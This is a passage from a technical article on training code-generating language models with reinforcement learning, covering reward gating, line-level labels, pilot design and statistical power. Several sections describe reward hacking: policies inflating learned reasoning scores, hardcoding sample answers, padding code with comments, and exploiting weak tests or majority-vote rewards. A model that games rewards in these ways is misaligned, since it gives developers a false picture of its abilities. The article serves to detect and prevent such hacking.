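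The results are for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on about 24,000 problems. The first column averages nine scores from four families of benchmarks, and the second gives the number of LiveCodeBench problems solved, calculated from the published percentages.

| Training | Average pass@1 | LiveCodeBench, of 166 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4% | 30 |
| GRPO with format and test rewards | 54.9% | 39 |
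| ReCode | 58.5% | 46 |

The gain over GRPO averages 3.6 points, but on LiveCodeBench it amounts to only seven more problems solved. The reward model chose the better reasoning in just 62.6% of 219 hand-checked pairs, so it is a little surprising that its scores helped.

The reasoning scores helped much less without the gate. Fan and colleagues tried adding Q for every program, and also multiplying it by the pass rate instead of T, which would let `max_run` keep three quarters of its reasoning score. Over the first 500 updates, both versions did worse than the gate, and plain addition did worst. With plain addition, the average reasoning score rose to nearly 1 within 50 updates while the benchmark score stalled. This was probably because the policy could raise its reward in any group of failures by writing reasoning that the reward model scored highly, even though a wrong program could never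 earn more than a correct one if both had the right format.

### Using line labels alongside a gate

A strict gate would discard the line scores of every failed program, even though those are the programs whose faults need locating. Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment and *BoostAPR* avoid this because they use test results to set the size and sign of a program's advantage, and line labels only to divide that advantage among the tokens.

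If every program in a group fails, there is no advantage to divide. Uniform groups are common. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), 57% of groups of eight answers were either all right or all wrong. A developer could use line scores as the reward in groups where every program fails and test results everywhere else. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites an experiment that used a process reward model only when every rollout failed. This avoided the reward hacking that occurred when the model's scores were the whole reward.

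### When there are no usable tests

When a gate relies on very weak tests, nearly every program passes and the quality score decides the ranking. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) notes that comprehensive tests for real software projects are hard to obtain.

*Option-GRPO* (2026) trains a model to use unfamiliar software libraries without any test cases. It gives a program a reward of 0.7 if its output has the expected type and 1 if it also passes automatically generated property tests, which check general statements about the output instead of exact values. Choosing the right properties is difficult. For `max_run`, a natural property is that the result is never smaller than the largest number in the list. The faulty function returns 0 for [−2, −1], which satisfies this property because 0 is larger than −1. A test that the result equals the sum of some run would catch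 the fault.

*Option-GRPO* also rewards a program for giving the same output as others in its group. If most of them start `best` at 0 by mistake, this rewards the mistake. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run that treated the majority answer as correct. The share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 updates, while the average reward kept rising.

A learned score can still be useful without tests. *SWE-RM* (2025) introduced a reward model that scores the work of coding agents without running it. Training with it gave a result on SWE-bench Verified 3 points higher than comparable training based on execution. A developer with no tests might do best to get reliable checks for a minority of tasks. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, correct answers for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose those problems deliberately, but not when they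 chose them at random.

### A pilot before buying line labels

Published gains from line labels come from other policies and tasks, so a developer should run a pilot before making a large purchase. The pilot starts with about 400 of the policy's recent failures on tasks whose tests the developer has checked. The developer sorts them by whether the program failed to compile, crashed, ran out of time, or finished with a wrong answer. Error messages usually give a line number for the first two types, and slowness often comes from the whole method rather than one line, so human line labels are most useful for programs that finish with a wrong answer. With 400 failures, the developer can estimate the share of wrong answers to within about 5 percentage points.

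The share of failures that are wrong answers limits how much the labels can raise the solve rate. Suppose the policy solves 60% of its tasks and 60% of its failures are wrong answers. Wrong answers make up 24% of all programs, so the labels would have to prevent one in twelve of them to raise the solve rate by 2 points. If only 10% of failures were wrong answers, the labels would have to prevent half of them, which is unlikely.

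Next, two annotators independently mark the faulty lines in about 100 of the wrong-answer programs. Because most lines are sound, two annotators who each blame a different line of `max_run` still agree on five lines out of seven. A better measure than simple agreement is

overlap = 2 × (lines marked by both) / (lines marked by the first + lines marked by the second)

which is 0 in this case. For comparison, two of Fan and colleagues reached kappas of 0.77 and 0.82 when they judged whether reasoning was sound and matched its code, which is probably easier than choosing a line. If the overlap is low, the developer should improve the marking rules before buying more labels. Timing the annotators also replaces the cost estimates from published studies with a real price.

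The developer then trains matched policies with equal budgets for annotation and computing.

| Run | What the budget buys |
|---|---|
| Tests | More tests, or repairs to existing ones |
| Verdicts | Right-or-wrong judgements of whole programs |
| Line labels | Marks on faulty lines |
| Shuffled line labels | The same marks, moved to random lines of the same programs |

At $50 an hour, $10,000 pays for 200 hours of test writing or about 240 human critiques. That could be enough critiques to check a model that marks lines, but it is probably too few to train one. The shuffled run reuses the marks from the line-label run but moves them to other lines, so its only new cost is computing. In `max_run`, for example, the mark might move from line 2 to line 5. The number of marked tokens and the total size of each update should stay the same.

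If the real labels beat the shuffled ones but not the extra tests, the labeled locations are useful, but the money is better spent on tests. If the real and shuffled labels do equally well and both beat the tests, the gain probably comes from concentrating updates on fewer tokens, which needs no annotators. Line labels are worth buying only if they beat the shuffled labels, the tests and the verdicts.

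All the runs have to start from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), because some models improve even with meaningless rewards. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which random rewards raised a Qwen model's score on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two checkpoints of one model had different outcomes after training on identical rollouts with identical random rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) traced gains from random rewards mainly to benchmark problems that the model had already seen, so the evaluation problems should also be newer than the model.

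The developer compares the finished policies on tasks and tests that none of the runs used. Such tests catch most crude shortcuts. *X-Coder* (2026) reports a manual inspection of 700 programs, which found 60 that hardcoded sample answers or returned a trivial guess. Of those 60, 59 failed every hidden test. Human reviewers can therefore concentrate on programs that pass, comparing pairs from different runs without knowing which run produced which program. With 200 pairs, the developer has about an 80% chance of detecting a 60–40 preference. The review would cost roughly $1,300 if each pair takes one developer 7.8 minutes.

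### How many problems it takes to detect a 2-point gain

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of evaluation problems needed to compare two models:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / δ²

Here δ is the gain to detect, and K is the number of programs sampled from each policy per problem. ω² is the variance across problems of the true difference between the policies. σ_A² and σ_B² are the average variances from sampling a single program from each policy. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 give a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gain. For δ = 0.02, n is 19,600 times the bracketed term.

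Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimated the bracket from very many model comparisons. With one answer per problem, the bracket is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is the models' score. Sampling more answers per problem shrinks only the σ terms, so it helps most when ω is small compared with the sampling noise. On one mathematics benchmark, ω was typically less than half the sampling noise. For two training runs from the same checkpoint on SWE-bench Verified, ω was about a sixth of the sampling noise.

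| Comparison | Programs per problem | Bracket | Problems needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical pair of models scoring about 50% | 1 | 0.25 | 4,900 |
| The same, if ω is half the sampling noise | 10 | 0.07 | 1,400 |
| The same, if ω is a sixth of the sampling noise | 10 | 0.031 | 600 |
| Policies that disagree as often as the two in *BoostAPR* | 1 | 0.095 | 1,900 |

A cautious plan would use about 2,000 problems with ten programs each. HumanEval, with one program per problem and scores near 50%, could reliably detect only gains of about 11 points or more. Comparing line labels with each of the other three runs creates three chances of a false alarm, and correcting for that takes about a third more problems.

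Related problems provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Miller found that allowing for groups of related questions could triple the standard error, so a developer who takes several tasks from one project should analyse them as a group. Repeated attempts at one task don't add independent tasks either. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) reports a study planned around the number of paired runs, but acknowledges that the study's power depended on its 36 tasks.

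The formula also leaves out differences between training runs. If scores from repeated runs have a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard error of 0.8 points from that source alone, however many problems the developer uses. Each method in the pilot therefore needs at least three runs. For a single pair of policies with one program per problem, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends McNemar's test, which uses only the problems that one policy solves and the other doesn't.

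### Warning signs during training

A rising reward is weak evidence of learning. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a model earned 149% more reward on average when the answer key contained its own earlier mistakes than when the key was correct. Reserved tests can expose an exploited test suite, and they are also a useful check on any other reward. If the reward keeps rising while passes on those tests stall, that is the warning sign. A steady gap between the two can be harmless. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, the average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 updates.

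Programs that get longer during training are another warning sign. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) lists several ways to make code look better without improving it, including more lines of comments than code, long but empty documentation and needlessly wordy variable names. The median length of passing programs and their ratio of comments to code are easy to track. ReCode's policy scored higher than the GRPO policy on LiveCodeBench while writing 23.4% fewer tokens, so better programs don't have to come with longer responses.

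If a model marks the lines, its agreement with people can fall as the policy changes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a model that checked answers rejected 68% of the wrong ones from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. To detect such a decline, annotators can periodically mark about 100 new programs without seeing the model's marks. That sample would reveal a fall from 80% to 60%, but could easily miss a fall of 5 points. Separately checking some of the programs with the highest rewards is also useful, because training reinforces mistakes in those programs most strongly. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) similarly recommends looking for high rewards that independent checks don't support.

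When agreement falls, the developer can return to a checkpoint saved before the pass rate on the reserved tests stopped rising, and retrain the scorer on the new labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that periodic retraining improved results on summarisation and chat, even without new labels. The retraining gave more weight to old examples that resembled the current policy's output. Until agreement recovers, the policy can continue training on test results alone.
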